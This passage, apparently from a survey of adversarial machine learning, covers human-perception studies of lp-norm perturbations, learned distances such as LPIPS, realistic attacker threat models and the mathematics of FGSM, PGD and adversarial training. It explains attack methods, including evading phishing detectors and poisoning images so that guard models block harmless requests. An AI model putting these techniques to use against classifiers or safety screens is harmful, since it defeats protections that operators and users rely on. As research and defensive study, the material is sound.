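The last two columns show results for two changes of the same ℓ2 size. People who saw one were nearly as accurate as before, while those who saw the other were wrong on more than four images in ten. The less accurate group was also much less confident, averaging 2.97 out of 5, against 4.37 for the other group.

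The study used thresholds much larger than today's budgets, so it doesn't show that perturbations within those budgets are visible. Its ℓ2 distance of 6 is twelve times the common 0.5, and its ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 is more than three times 8/255. The researchers chose 6 by trial because they found no published limit for imperceptible changes in ℓ2. They concede that people might not be fooled at lower thresholds, and they warn against reading their results as proof that earlier adversarial examples were visible. Their measure was also insensitive, since people notice speckles in an image long before they misidentify the object in it.

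### The point where a change becomes noticeable

Sen and colleagues raised the last objection themselves and measured visibility directly. They used photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 pixels square. Participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change one step at a time, could step back to see the original again, and submitted the image where they first noticed a difference. The group recruited 68 people through an online work platform and kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks, in which a picture suddenly turned noisy at the twentieth step.

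Each photograph had ten patterns of change. Two came from attacking a network with the fast gradient sign method and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps and returns to the norm ball after each. In the other eight, a chosen set of colour values moved by the same amount, dark values up and light values down. The sets ranged from one value to all 268,203.

These eight patterns allow a test of every ℓp norm at once. If s values each change by an amount a, the size of the change is

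$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(s\,a^p\right)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}$$

If some ℓp norm did measure visibility, each photograph would have a threshold r, and a change would become noticeable when a·s^{1/p} reached r. Two patterns with the same s would therefore become noticeable at the same a in the same photograph, whatever the value of p.

Participants did not notice changes to the same number of values at the same brightness level. On the cat, they noticed a change to 288 red values around the eyes at a median of 37 levels, but needed 62 when the 288 values were scattered at random. On the panda, they needed 57.5 levels to notice a change to 288 scattered red values, but only 31 when the change affected all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, which is also 288 values. The formula also implies that if more values change, people should notice at a smaller a, or at the same a under ℓ∞. But on the panda,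 people noticed a change to a central box at 6 levels and a change to the whole photograph only at 9.5. The group suspects that the edge of the box stood out against the black and white fur.

The fast gradient sign method and the whole-photograph pattern, an even fade towards mid-grey, both shift nearly every value by an equal amount, so at the same strength the two changes have practically the same size under every ℓp norm. Participants noticed the attack on the panda at a median ℓ1 size of 1,068,581, or about 4 levels per value, but noticed the fade only at a median of 9.5 levels per value. Noise is easier to see than a fade, and no ℓp norm reflects the difference, because the norms depend only on how much each value changes and not on how the changes are arranged.

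Of the measures the group tried, the ℓ3 norm gave the least variable sizes for just-noticeable changes, though they still varied a lot. SSIM did worse, and so did the earth mover's distance, which measures how much brightness one would have to redistribute to turn one image's histogram into the other's. The group also compared images by their activations in the last hidden layer of Inception v3, a standard image classifier. On the macaw, just-noticeable red dots changed those activations by a median of 1.8, and a just-noticeable PGD attack changed them by 13.6. The group had computed the attack against Inception v3, so one would expect a large shift in that network.

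The experiment is limited because it used only three photographs and participants watched each change grow out of the original. Someone inspecting images in practice may never see the original, and would probably miss more.

### Ratings of attacked photographs

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, got results more favorable to one of the norms. They altered twelve photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, which gave 360 images. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, eighteen people saw each altered image beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible). The group then checked how well 18 measures, including the three usual norms, predicted the average ratings.

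| Measure | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD, the best of the 18 | 0.973 |
| ℓ2 | 0.958 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| ℓ0 | 0.915 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.645 |

The group concluded that ℓp norms are unsuitable for measuring visible damage. This is right about ℓ∞, which came last by a wide margin, but too harsh on ℓ2. By rank correlation, ℓ2 tied for second place with PSNR, a standard engineering measure of noise. They tied because, for images of equal size, PSNR is ℓ2 distance on a different, inverted scale. On a second correlation, which also depends on the shape of the relationship, ℓ2 scored 0.914, behind several of the specialized measures.

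ℓ2 does well here but fails the tests of Sen and colleagues because the two experiments varied different things. All 360 images here contained noise from similar attacks on a single network, at strengths from invisible to very annoying, and more noise of one kind looks worse. Sen's group held visibility fixed at the threshold and varied the pattern. A norm can rank amounts of similar noise and still fail to predict how people compare noise with a fade, or a change around the eyes with one in the background. ℓ∞ probably fails even at ranking similar noise because it measures only the largest change to any value, so an attack that changes a few pixels a lot and the rest barely at all gets a high score.

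### A neural network as the judge

The obvious remedy is to ask people, as *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) did. In its attack, a program generates a small batch of altered images, a person picks those that look most like the original, and the program uses them to generate the next batch. Around ten such questions were enough to find an image that a network misclassified. The method found adversarial examples even for networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. Different people's choices agreed well with one another, though not always with the ℓ1 norm. But adversarial training uses far too many altered images for people to choose them all.

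Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed to replace the person with a neural network. They started from the threat model that the norm ball was supposed to approximate, the set of all changes that people cannot see. To make it computable they used LPIPS, a learned distance from 2018. A program feeds both images to an image classifier and records the activations, the numbers that the network's internal layers produce. After some rescaling, it joins the activations for an image x into one long list φ(x). The distance is then

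$$d(x_1, x_2) = \|\phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2)\|_2$$

This is still an ℓ2 norm, but it compares what the network has computed from the images and not the pixels themselves.

To test whether LPIPS distance tracks what people can see, researchers showed online participants an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same or different. The test covered seven attacks at three strengths, with 2,800 pairs and about 14,000 answers. Participants called identical images different only 4.1% of the time. When LPIPS used AlexNet, an older image classifier, as its network, the distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This correlation was computed from averages for whole attacks, so LPIPS may not predict visibility as well for a single image.

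An attack bounded by this distance is harder to run than one bounded by a norm. Under ℓ∞, PGD moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss and then clips any pixel that has gone too far. Under LPIPS, neither operation is simple, because the shape of the allowed region depends on the network. One of the group's two attacks approximates both. The other, which proved stronger, turns the limit into a penalty and maximizes

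$$\mathcal{L}(f(\tilde{x}), y) - \lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\; d(\tilde{x}, x) - \epsilon\bigr)$$

The first term grows as the output of the classifier f moves away from the correct label y. The second is zero while the altered image x̃ stays within distance ε of the original, and grows once it leaves. The attack starts with a small λ and multiplies it by ten whenever a round ends with the image outside that distance. If the image is still outside after five rounds, the attack moves it back within ε.

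Training against LPIPS-bounded changes gave broad protection. On CIFAR-10, the group tested networks against four attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, a slight warping of the image and a shift in its colours. A network trained against LPIPS changes withstood all four on 27.8% of test images, compared with 1.0% for a network trained only against ℓ∞ changes. However, the LPIPS-trained network looks like a poor defense when judged on the usual ℓ∞ ball, where its accuracy was 28.7%, compared with 49.0% for the ℓ∞-trained network. It was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 71.6% compared with 86.8%.

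Using a network to decide which changes are small enough to count as attacks on networks is also somewhat circular. In a 2014 passage that Sharif and colleagues quote, Goodfellow's group called adversarial examples especially disappointing because many people in computer vision used distances between network features to approximate how people see. Adversarial examples showed that a change too slight to see can move those features a long way. The 13.6 that Sen's group measured on the macaw is an example of such a shift, though they used a single layer of the attacked network, while LPIPS combines several layers, usually of a different network.

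*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines how robust these distances are to imperceptible changes. This also matters in practice because someone could invisibly alter copyrighted pictures so that software for finding copies no longer matches them. If a tiny change can produce a large LPIPS distance, the LPIPS ball leaves out changes that people can't see. If an obvious change can produce a small distance, the ball includes changes that people see easily, and an attack that searches the ball for images that fool the classifier might find them. Laidlaw and colleagues included images from their own two attacks in the study with people, but those attacks were designed to fool the classifier, not to find images on which LPIPS and people disagree.

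This is probably the main reason the learned distance did not displace the norm ball. ℓp norms misjudge visibility too, but anyone can work out exactly which images are in the ball. With LPIPS, that depends on which network computes the distance, and in one version of the training method that network is the classifier itself, so the ball changes shape during training. SSIM does not use a network, but it can also misjudge similarity. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of 0.95 between two portraits with different faces, and only 0.87 between one of the portraits and a noisy copy of itself.

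### How small is invisible

The norm's flaws don't matter if the ball is so small that people can't see any of the changes it allows. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet classifier on some photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, and wrote that such changes are impossible to detect visually. They didn't test this on people, but the measurements of Sen and colleagues are consistent with it. Participants noticed the PGD attack on the macaw at a median ℓ2 size of about 1,049, which is a root-mean-square change of 2 levels per value. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/255 allows each value to change by at most 1 level, so the root-mean-square change can be at most half that median. This is good evidence but not proof, because ten patterns don't cover everything in the ball and half the participants noticed the attack at sizes below the median.

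At 8/255 the claim no longer holds in general. A fast gradient sign method change of that size is about twice as strong as the smallest one the typical participant noticed on the panda, while most participants would have missed an even fade of the same size. The exact thresholds may differ for CIFAR-10 pictures, which are much smaller. When the change affected only one colour value of one pixel, many participants gave up without seeing any difference at 128 levels, an ℓ∞ distance of 0.5.

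## Whether attackers need their changes to be small

Many defense papers argued that invisible changes are dangerous because nobody would notice the attack and stop it. Gilmer and colleagues collected examples of this language. One paper warned of attackers "slightly altering the car's body", and another stressed that a change could be "quasi-imperceptible to a human". *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) states the usual expectation that even administrators who inspect the data by hand are unlikely to identify the attack.

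This argument justifies the norm ball only if four conditions hold. Someone must look at the input before it does any harm. That person must be able to recognize a larger change as tampering, and must be in a position to stop the attack. The attacker must also have to start from a particular input, since otherwise he could look for one that the model already gets wrong. If any of these conditions fails, the attacker can use an input outside the ball.

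Liu and colleagues tested whether published attacks were stealthy by running 20 of them on six image collections. Ten altered the inputs to an ordinary model, with a default limit of 8/255 on the size of the change where the attack needed one. The other ten were backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden trigger in the model. From more than 1,500 questionnaire responses, they concluded that most of the attacks made changes people could see. Gilmer and colleagues had also remarked that the changes in newer papers were usually large enough to notice. A defender may sensibly prepare for larger changes than a stealthy attacker would make, but then stealth no longer explains the choice of limit.

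### Five levels of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues ranked attackers from most to least restricted in what they may submit, and looked for real situations at each level.

| Level | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so that people cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Illegal streaming of a pay-per-view boxing match |
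| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks like a real input to a person | Banned visitors getting past guards and face-recognition cameras |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content or function | Email spam |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

A pirate who streams a boxing match has to get past software that looks for copies of the broadcast. His viewers want him to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping or a wide border as long as they can enjoy the fight. In practice, pirates already crop their videos or film a television screen. Someone who posts a compromising photograph to harass the person in it must also preserve the content, though the people who see it neither help nor oppose the attacker.

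The guards in the face-recognition scenario don't know every banned face, so they have no original to compare with a disguise. They check that each visitor's face is uncovered and that nobody behaves suspiciously. Any member of the banned group may try to get in, wearing any disguise that looks like a real face. Spammers often build an image from scratch around their advertisement, in which case no original exists. The phone thief works unobserved and can hold anything in front of the camera.

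For the most restricted level, the group looked for a real product, service or system that someone would have reason to attack, and where the altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original. They found no compelling example. Attackers often benefit from subtlety because it lets them deny the attack more easily or keep using it for longer. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one, or with a different starting input, so his preference for stealth doesn't limit what he can do. The group called its scenarios sketches and allowed that a suitable case might still emerge.

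### Stop signs, malware and license plates

Perhaps the most common example in the defense papers was an attacker who alters a stop sign very slightly to fool self-driving cars and make them crash at an intersection. Gilmer and colleagues point out that he could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over works in any light and from any angle, and it doesn't require the machine learning expertise that a subtle alteration does. The alteration also may not fool the model in the car. Wind also blows signs over, so designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

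An attacker who alters a traffic sign needs the change to look innocent, but it doesn't have to be small. Looking innocent matters because a subtly altered sign might stay up for months, while a fallen one attracts attention. The attack in *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) imitates cracks, fading and dirt on traffic signs, which drivers can see but have no reason to question. In *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* (2020), Tong, Guo and colleagues observe that physical attacks typically aim to be unsuspicious even if people can perceive them, and that there is no universal notion of "unsuspicious". They propose allowing much larger changes in the background of an image than in the foreground, as long as the background doesn't start to attract attention.

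A malware author wants a program that still does its damage but that a detector classifies as harmless. Nobody checks whether the program resembles an earlier version. At least two defense papers nevertheless used an ℓ0 bound, which limits how many of the features a detector extracts from a file the attacker can change. Gilmer and colleagues found it implausible that malware authors would accept such a limit. Malware authors can rewrite code in a vast number of ways that preserve its function, and sophisticated ones already encrypt the harmful part and randomize the routine that decrypts it. Carlini (2021) says more bluntly in a set of slides that "Lp perturbations don't matter" for malware.

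A norm can still represent how hard it is for an attacker to make changes, as it did in some older security research. Gilmer and colleagues accept the ℓ0 limit in one earlier spam study because it had a realistic justification. They also allow that an imperfect malware detector may be useful if it relies on features that are hard to alter.

When a person does look at the input, an invisible change can defeat the attacker's own purpose. One paper suggested that a driver might subtly alter his license plate so that traffic cameras misread it. But people may review the photographs, and anyone ticketed by mistake can contest the ticket. Anyone who looks at the photograph will still see the right number. A clear spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, or simulated mud, would hide the number from human reviewers too. Similarly, if an attacker subtly alters a check so that a cash machine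 reads a larger amount, a bank teller who examines the image will see the original amount. An intruder who must impersonate an authorized person would also prefer a good prosthetic mask to patterned glasses, because the mask fools the guard as well as the camera.

### An attack that changes nothing

Under the standard rules, the attacker receives a random test image and wins if the model already misclassifies it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack because each misclassified some unaltered test images.

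Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, works out what happens when the attacker can also repeat a mistake. If a model misclassifies a share r of ordinary inputs, he needs 1/r attempts on average to find one. If he may submit m inputs in total and repeats the mistake for the rest, the model's error rate is about

$$\tilde{r} = \frac{m - 1/r}{m}$$

An attacker needs about 50 attempts to find an image that a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary error rate of 2% gets wrong. If the attacker may submit 10,000 images, the size of the test set, the error rate rises to about 99.5%.

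A defense that lowers accuracy on ordinary images shortens this search. For example, the network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ changes misclassified 13.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. An attacker submitting such images would need fewer than eight attempts on average, despite the network's robustness to small changes. Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers whose defenses raised test error, and recommend assuming that any such increase makes a system less secure.

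Twitter users with no apparent expertise had already carried out something close to this attack on "Not Hotdog", a phone app that classifies photographs as showing a hot dog or not. They posted pictures that fooled it, including ones of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

The test-set attack suits only an attacker who doesn't mind which mistake the model makes. Someone who needs to get his own face past a camera gains nothing from learning that the camera misidentifies a stranger.

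### Goodfellow's dissent

A separate subsection of the 2018 paper presents Ian Goodfellow's disagreement with his coauthors about what test error reveals. The others thought that making mistakes on a larger volume of the possible inputs should only make a classifier easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the volume of errors usually doesn't matter. He thought security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them, and whether different models share them, so that an attack prepared on one model can be used on another.

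His example was the fast gradient sign method, which produces a single altered version of each image. Together these versions take up zero volume in the space of possible images, but an undefended model misclassifies them with very high probability, and the attacker knows exactly how to find them.

A model with lower test error can be easier to attack. In a hypothetical case, model A misclassifies 5% of ordinary photographs, in no discoverable pattern, while model B misclassifies only the 1% that have a yellow border. An attacker who knows about the border and gets one attempt succeeds 5% of the time against A and every time against B.

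Goodfellow wanted researchers to weigh ordinary accuracy against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect an attacker. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, the overall error rate is

$$(1-q)\,e_{\text{ordinary}} + q\,e_{\text{attack}}$$

He cited a comparison he had made with two colleagues, in which a defense called adversarial logit pairing was a better choice than an undefended model only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That threshold holds for one ten-step attack within an ℓ∞ limit, so it would change with a stronger attack or a different kind of attacker.

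In 2019 Goodfellow argued that reducing test error, as his coauthors had advised, does not defend against an attacker who repeats mistakes. To limit such an attacker to a 5% error rate over 10,000 inputs, a model would need an ordinary error rate of about one in 10,000. He believed that for many tasks even the best possible classifier makes more mistakes than that. Adversarial training and certified defenses don't stop this attacker either, because the model stays the same after deployment, so a mistake that works once will keep working. Adding randomness also fails if the attacker can find an input for which the correct class isn't the model's most likely answer. He recommended research on models that keep changing while in use.

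The same article describes a case where the usual score, averaged over random starting inputs, is informative. An intruder wears glasses with patterned frames to fool a face-recognition system, and a guard may arrest him if he fails. He can't keep trying until something works, so a low success rate across the population deters him. If he can buy a copy of the system and test it at home, most of the deterrent disappears. Someone who uploads fake images from anonymous accounts can see without risk which ones a detector flags. In both cases, how safely the attacker can experiment matters more than the size of the change. The glasses are in plain view, and nobody checks whether the fake images resemble an original, so neither attacker needs to keep his changes small.

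### A research problem or a threat

Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers either to study attackers that a real system might face or to give a more specific reason for studying small changes, probably one unrelated to security. Goodfellow gave such a reason in a footnote. He considered work on small-norm changes useful basic research when it illuminates fundamental techniques, shortcomings or advances in deep networks, and he thought it might later have implications for security.

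Catherine Olsson drew a similar line in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). The unsolved research problem was that nobody knew how to make a capable image classifier ignore every small change, and the reason could be worth finding even if no criminal would ever exploit the failure. A threat model, by contrast, has to describe an attacker someone may actually face. Olsson thought machine learning experts were usually aware of this distinction, but that people in the media and policy often missed it.

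Nicholas Carlini used the distinction in a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, to discuss an image of a cat that a model classified as guacamole. "This is not a real threat", he said, but he thought it pointed to something fundamental about how easily models can fail in settings that matter. This argument for small-norm research doesn't assume that attackers need to be stealthy, but it also can't support the claim that a defense against perturbations inside the norm ball makes a deployed product safer.

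### What real attackers do

The scenarios of 2018 came from reasoning about what attackers would probably prefer. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for evidence of what attackers actually do. Searching a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

The group then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate the websites of real companies to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used cheap tricks, often several on one page:

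- 25 pages changed the style of the company's name.
- 23 blurred its logo.
- 20 cropped the image.
- 16 left out the company's name.
- 11 stretched the logo.

Phishers have used such tricks for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image. Many of the changes are plainly visible, but victims see the phishing page without the genuine page beside it for comparison.

This is good evidence that visible changes work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses invisible ones. The researchers searched only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they would have missed any attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. They also searched by looking at screenshots, where invisible changes are hard to spot. They acknowledged that they couldn't be sure how an attacker had made any particular page.

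Apruzzese and colleagues also analyzed a 2021 competition in which contestants altered the HTML of ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. The rules required the displayed pages to look the same as before. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the winners needed only 320 queries. A norm ball around the displayed image would not describe these changes, because they alter the code and leave the image the same.

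Company practice supports the same conclusion. At Facebook, the classifier that judges the content of a post is the last of four layers of defense against spam. The earlier layers check for automated behavior, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity, and a blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught him. A small change to an image may fool the classifier without getting the spammer past the other layers. The head of AI at the security company Sophos argued that computing an adversarial example costs criminals less than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious signature.

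In response to the objection that real attackers don't use gradients, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that they could try random changes and keep the best. Researchers can therefore use gradients to simulate a patient attacker who works by trial and error. But this argument gives no reason to limit the search to small changes within a norm ball.

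*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still judges gradient attacks impractical against systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients, and the system is not meant to answer their queries. The features of network traffic are also highly correlated and constrained, so an attacker can't adjust each one freely, as with pixels in an image. The paper considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model more practical.

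*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders can access. It found that all six of the most studied kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, were relevant in practice. But research often assumed that attackers had more access than they do in practice, for instance by allowing them too many queries. These findings support tighter limits on what an attacker can learn about a model, but give no reason to limit the size of the attacker's changes.

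### Attacks that a person might notice

*SoK* (2024), a survey that adopts Gilmer and colleagues' levels, reports that researchers historically studied indistinguishable and content-preserving changes but have recently extended their work to less restricted attackers, who use non-suspicious and content-constrained inputs. The survey treats perfect indistinguishability as a goal and uses a looser notion of stealth in practice.

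In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) argue that a real-world attack's images must escape human notice, survive compression and evade automatic detection. They altered photographs of cats so that a classifier would label them as dogs, using an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, well above the usual one. One existing attack, SimBA-DCT, did well with human judges, but only 1.3% of its images kept nearly all their effect after JPEG compression. The group's own attack made coarser changes, and 18.7% of its images did so. Compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, so making a change subtler can also make it less likely to work.

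The best recent case for stealth involves guard models, which screen the pictures and text that users send to an AI service. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026), an attacker alters harmless pictures so that a guard model will classify them as unsafe, then posts them online. When an unsuspecting user includes one in a request, the service refuses to answer. The attack depends on people sharing the pictures, and they may stop if they notice tampering, so the paper requires the changes to be imperceptible.

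This attacker has more reason to keep his changes small than any attacker in the 2018 scenarios. But the people who find his pictures online often won't have seen the originals, so a visible change might work just as well if it looked like ordinary poor image quality. He also chooses which pictures to alter, whereas under the standard rules he gets one at random. With an openly available guard model, he can test each picture before posting it. If the model withstood his attack on 70% of pictures, he could post only the other 30%.

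## The norm ball makes attack, training and proof computable

One advantage of the norm ball, regardless of what attackers want or what people can see, is that it can be defined in a single line of mathematics. Researchers can use that definition to work out how to attack a model, train it against the attack, and in some cases prove that no attack inside the ball can succeed.

### The worst change to a linear score

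Suppose a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, has three inputs with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5). An attacker wants to raise the score and may change each input by at most ε = 0.1. Each input adds to the score separately, so he can pick the best change for one without thinking about the others. He raises the first and third inputs by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, and the score rises by

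$$0.1\times 2 + 0.1\times 1 + 0.1\times 0.5 = 0.35$$

For any weights w, the worst change in the ℓ∞ ball is ε·sign(w), so the attacker doesn't have to search for it. This change shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

An ℓ2 ball of the same radius limits the combined size of the changes to all inputs. The attacker does best by changing each input in proportion to its weight, which shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂, or about 0.23 here. The same formulas let us calculate by hand an input's exact distance to a linear model's decision boundary. If the score is 0.35 above the threshold, that distance is 0.35/‖w‖₁ = 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 0.35/‖w‖₂ ≈ 0.15 in ℓ2.

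### From linear scores to neural networks

A neural network isn't linear, but over a short enough distance its loss behaves almost as if it were. Write g for the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss rises as each input value increases. Then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta$$

The first term doesn't depend on the attacker's change δ. Maximizing the second term is the same linear problem as before, with g in place of w, so the answer is δ = ε·sign(g). This is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one gradient calculation. The ball's small radius makes the linear approximation plausible, and its shape determines the formula for δ.

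For logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, the method finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misread 1.6% of ordinary digits and 99% of digits altered at ε = 0.25.

Tiny changes add up to even more in a photograph than in a 784-pixel digit. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear score gives every value a weight of size m, some positive and some negative. Moving every value by 1/255 in the harmful direction shifts the score by

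$$150{,}528 \times \frac{m}{255} \approx 590\,m$$

Changing a single pixel value from black to white shifts it by only m. If the attacker picks each direction at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is about √150,528 × m/255, or 1.5m. The chosen change is therefore 388 times as strong as random noise of the same ℓ∞ size.

This is also why training on random noise does little to protect a network against attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random noise of ±ε added to each pixel, it still misclassified 86.2% of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without the noise.

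### Dual norms and the choice of p

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 answers are cases of one rule. For any p of at least 1,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\,\|w\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

The norm on the right is called the dual of the norm on the left. For the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and a budget of 0.1, the rule gives these results:

| Ball | Best change to the three inputs | Dual norm | Shift in the score |
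|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | ℓ1 | 0.35 |
| ℓ2 | (0.087, −0.044, 0.022) | ℓ2 | 0.23 |
| ℓ1.5 | (0.092, −0.023, 0.006) | ℓ3 | 0.21 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | ℓ∞ | 0.20 |

Under ℓ∞ and ℓ2, an attacker can use one gradient to change every coordinate of the input at once. Under ℓ1, the best single step applies the whole perturbation to one coordinate, so an attack that just repeats this step makes slow progress.

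The ℓ0 count has no dual norm because it isn't a norm. On a linear score, the attacker can still pick the few inputs that can move the score furthest in his favor and push each to the end of its range. This doesn't work on a network, because the gradient describes small changes and an ℓ0 attacker makes a few large ones. The effect of changing one pixel also depends on which others he changes, and choosing ten pixels from a 784-pixel digit allows more than 10²² combinations. Carlini and Wagner still built an ℓ0 attack, but the attacker has no formula like ε·sign(g) for his first step.

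Convenience explains why researchers avoided ℓ0 better than it explains why they settled on p = 1, 2 or ∞ among the true norms. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, observe that papers regularly default to those three values without further investigation. They ran attacks at values of p from 1 to 2 on nine networks and four image datasets. For each p, they set the budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level, which made the attacks equally effective. They measured how sparse each perturbation was (how few pixels carried most of the change) and how smooth it was, because earlier work had linked both properties to being hard to see.

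The best compromise came at p between 1.3 and 1.5. The best values for convolutional networks clustered around 1.3, while those for transformers were usually higher and varied more. At each step, the attacks solved the linear problem in the table, with the added constraint that pixels stay in range, so they didn't need to project back to the ball. An earlier group had already found a closed-form solution to this constrained problem. An ℓ1.5 ball is therefore nearly as workable as an ℓ2 ball, and much of its neglect is probably due to habit.

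The study doesn't establish that ℓ1.5 is a better threat model. Duhme and colleagues tested no values of p above 2, so they left out ℓ∞, and they didn't ask people whether the changes were visible. Their surprising result that sparsity peaks near p = 1.3, not at 1, is also partly due to their use of a different attack algorithm at exactly p = 1.

### Training against the worst change

In Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem, attack and training are two halves of one formula:

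$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, S is the set of allowed changes, and the expectation is an average over images x with labels y. The attacker looks for the allowed change that maximizes the loss, while the trainer looks for weights that minimize the average of that maximum. If the maximum is close to zero on every image, no allowed change causes an error, whatever method an attacker uses.

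For logistic regression the inner problem disappears. With labels y of +1 and −1, the worst ℓ∞ change lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by exactly ε‖w‖₁, so Goodfellow and colleagues could train on the worst case by putting the reduced margin into the usual loss:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)}\right)$$

With a deep network, researchers have to search for the worst change. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, with steps of size α:

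$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The symbol Π stands for projection, which replaces a point outside the ball with the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ ball around an original x⁰, the projection is one line of code per pixel:

$$x_i \leftarrow \min\left(\max\left(x_i,\; x^0_i-\varepsilon\right),\; x^0_i+\varepsilon\right)$$

If a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, three upward steps bring it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53. For the ℓ2 ball, the projection scales any change longer than ε down to length ε. Nobody can write a comparable rule for the set of all images that look the same to a person, and Laidlaw and colleagues had to approximate the projection even for the learned distance LPIPS.

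Although projection is easy, the search can still fall short, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks inside the ball and a method that climbs the nearest one may miss the highest. Mądry and colleagues note that earlier researchers had given up on the full problem for this reason and settled for the linear approximation. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues took several images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started the search from 100,000 random points in the ball around each image, and ran each search until the loss stopped rising.

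The searches ended at different peaks, about as far apart as two random points in the ball and in directions nearly at right angles to each other. But the peaks had nearly the same height, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The group therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much higher peaks than projected gradient descent does. If so, a network trained against projected gradient descent should resist all other attacks that rely only on gradients.

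They compared this with modern cryptography, where a code only has to withstand attackers whose computing time grows no faster than polynomially with the size of the problem. They proposed to judge networks against every attacker who uses only gradients. The comparison is useful, but it makes the machine learning standard look stronger than it is, because cryptographers limit the amount of computation and allow any method, while the limit here is on the method. The group acknowledged that researchers don't yet understand the computational complexity of many machine learning problems well enough to copy the cryptographic definition, and that an isolated, much higher peak might exist. Even 100,000 searches can miss a peak that occupies a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions.

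Once the search has found a bad change to an image, training proceeds as usual on the altered image. The group found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

### Proof by intervals

The ball's simple shape makes it possible in some cases to prove that the ball contains no adversarial example, which a failed search can't do. One family of methods goes through the network layer by layer, computing for each layer a set guaranteed to contain every value its neurons could take for any input in the ball. The simplest version computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron.

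Take a network with two inputs and two neurons, each of which outputs zero if its total is negative:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\; x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1-x_2), \qquad s = h_1 - h_2 - 0.5$$

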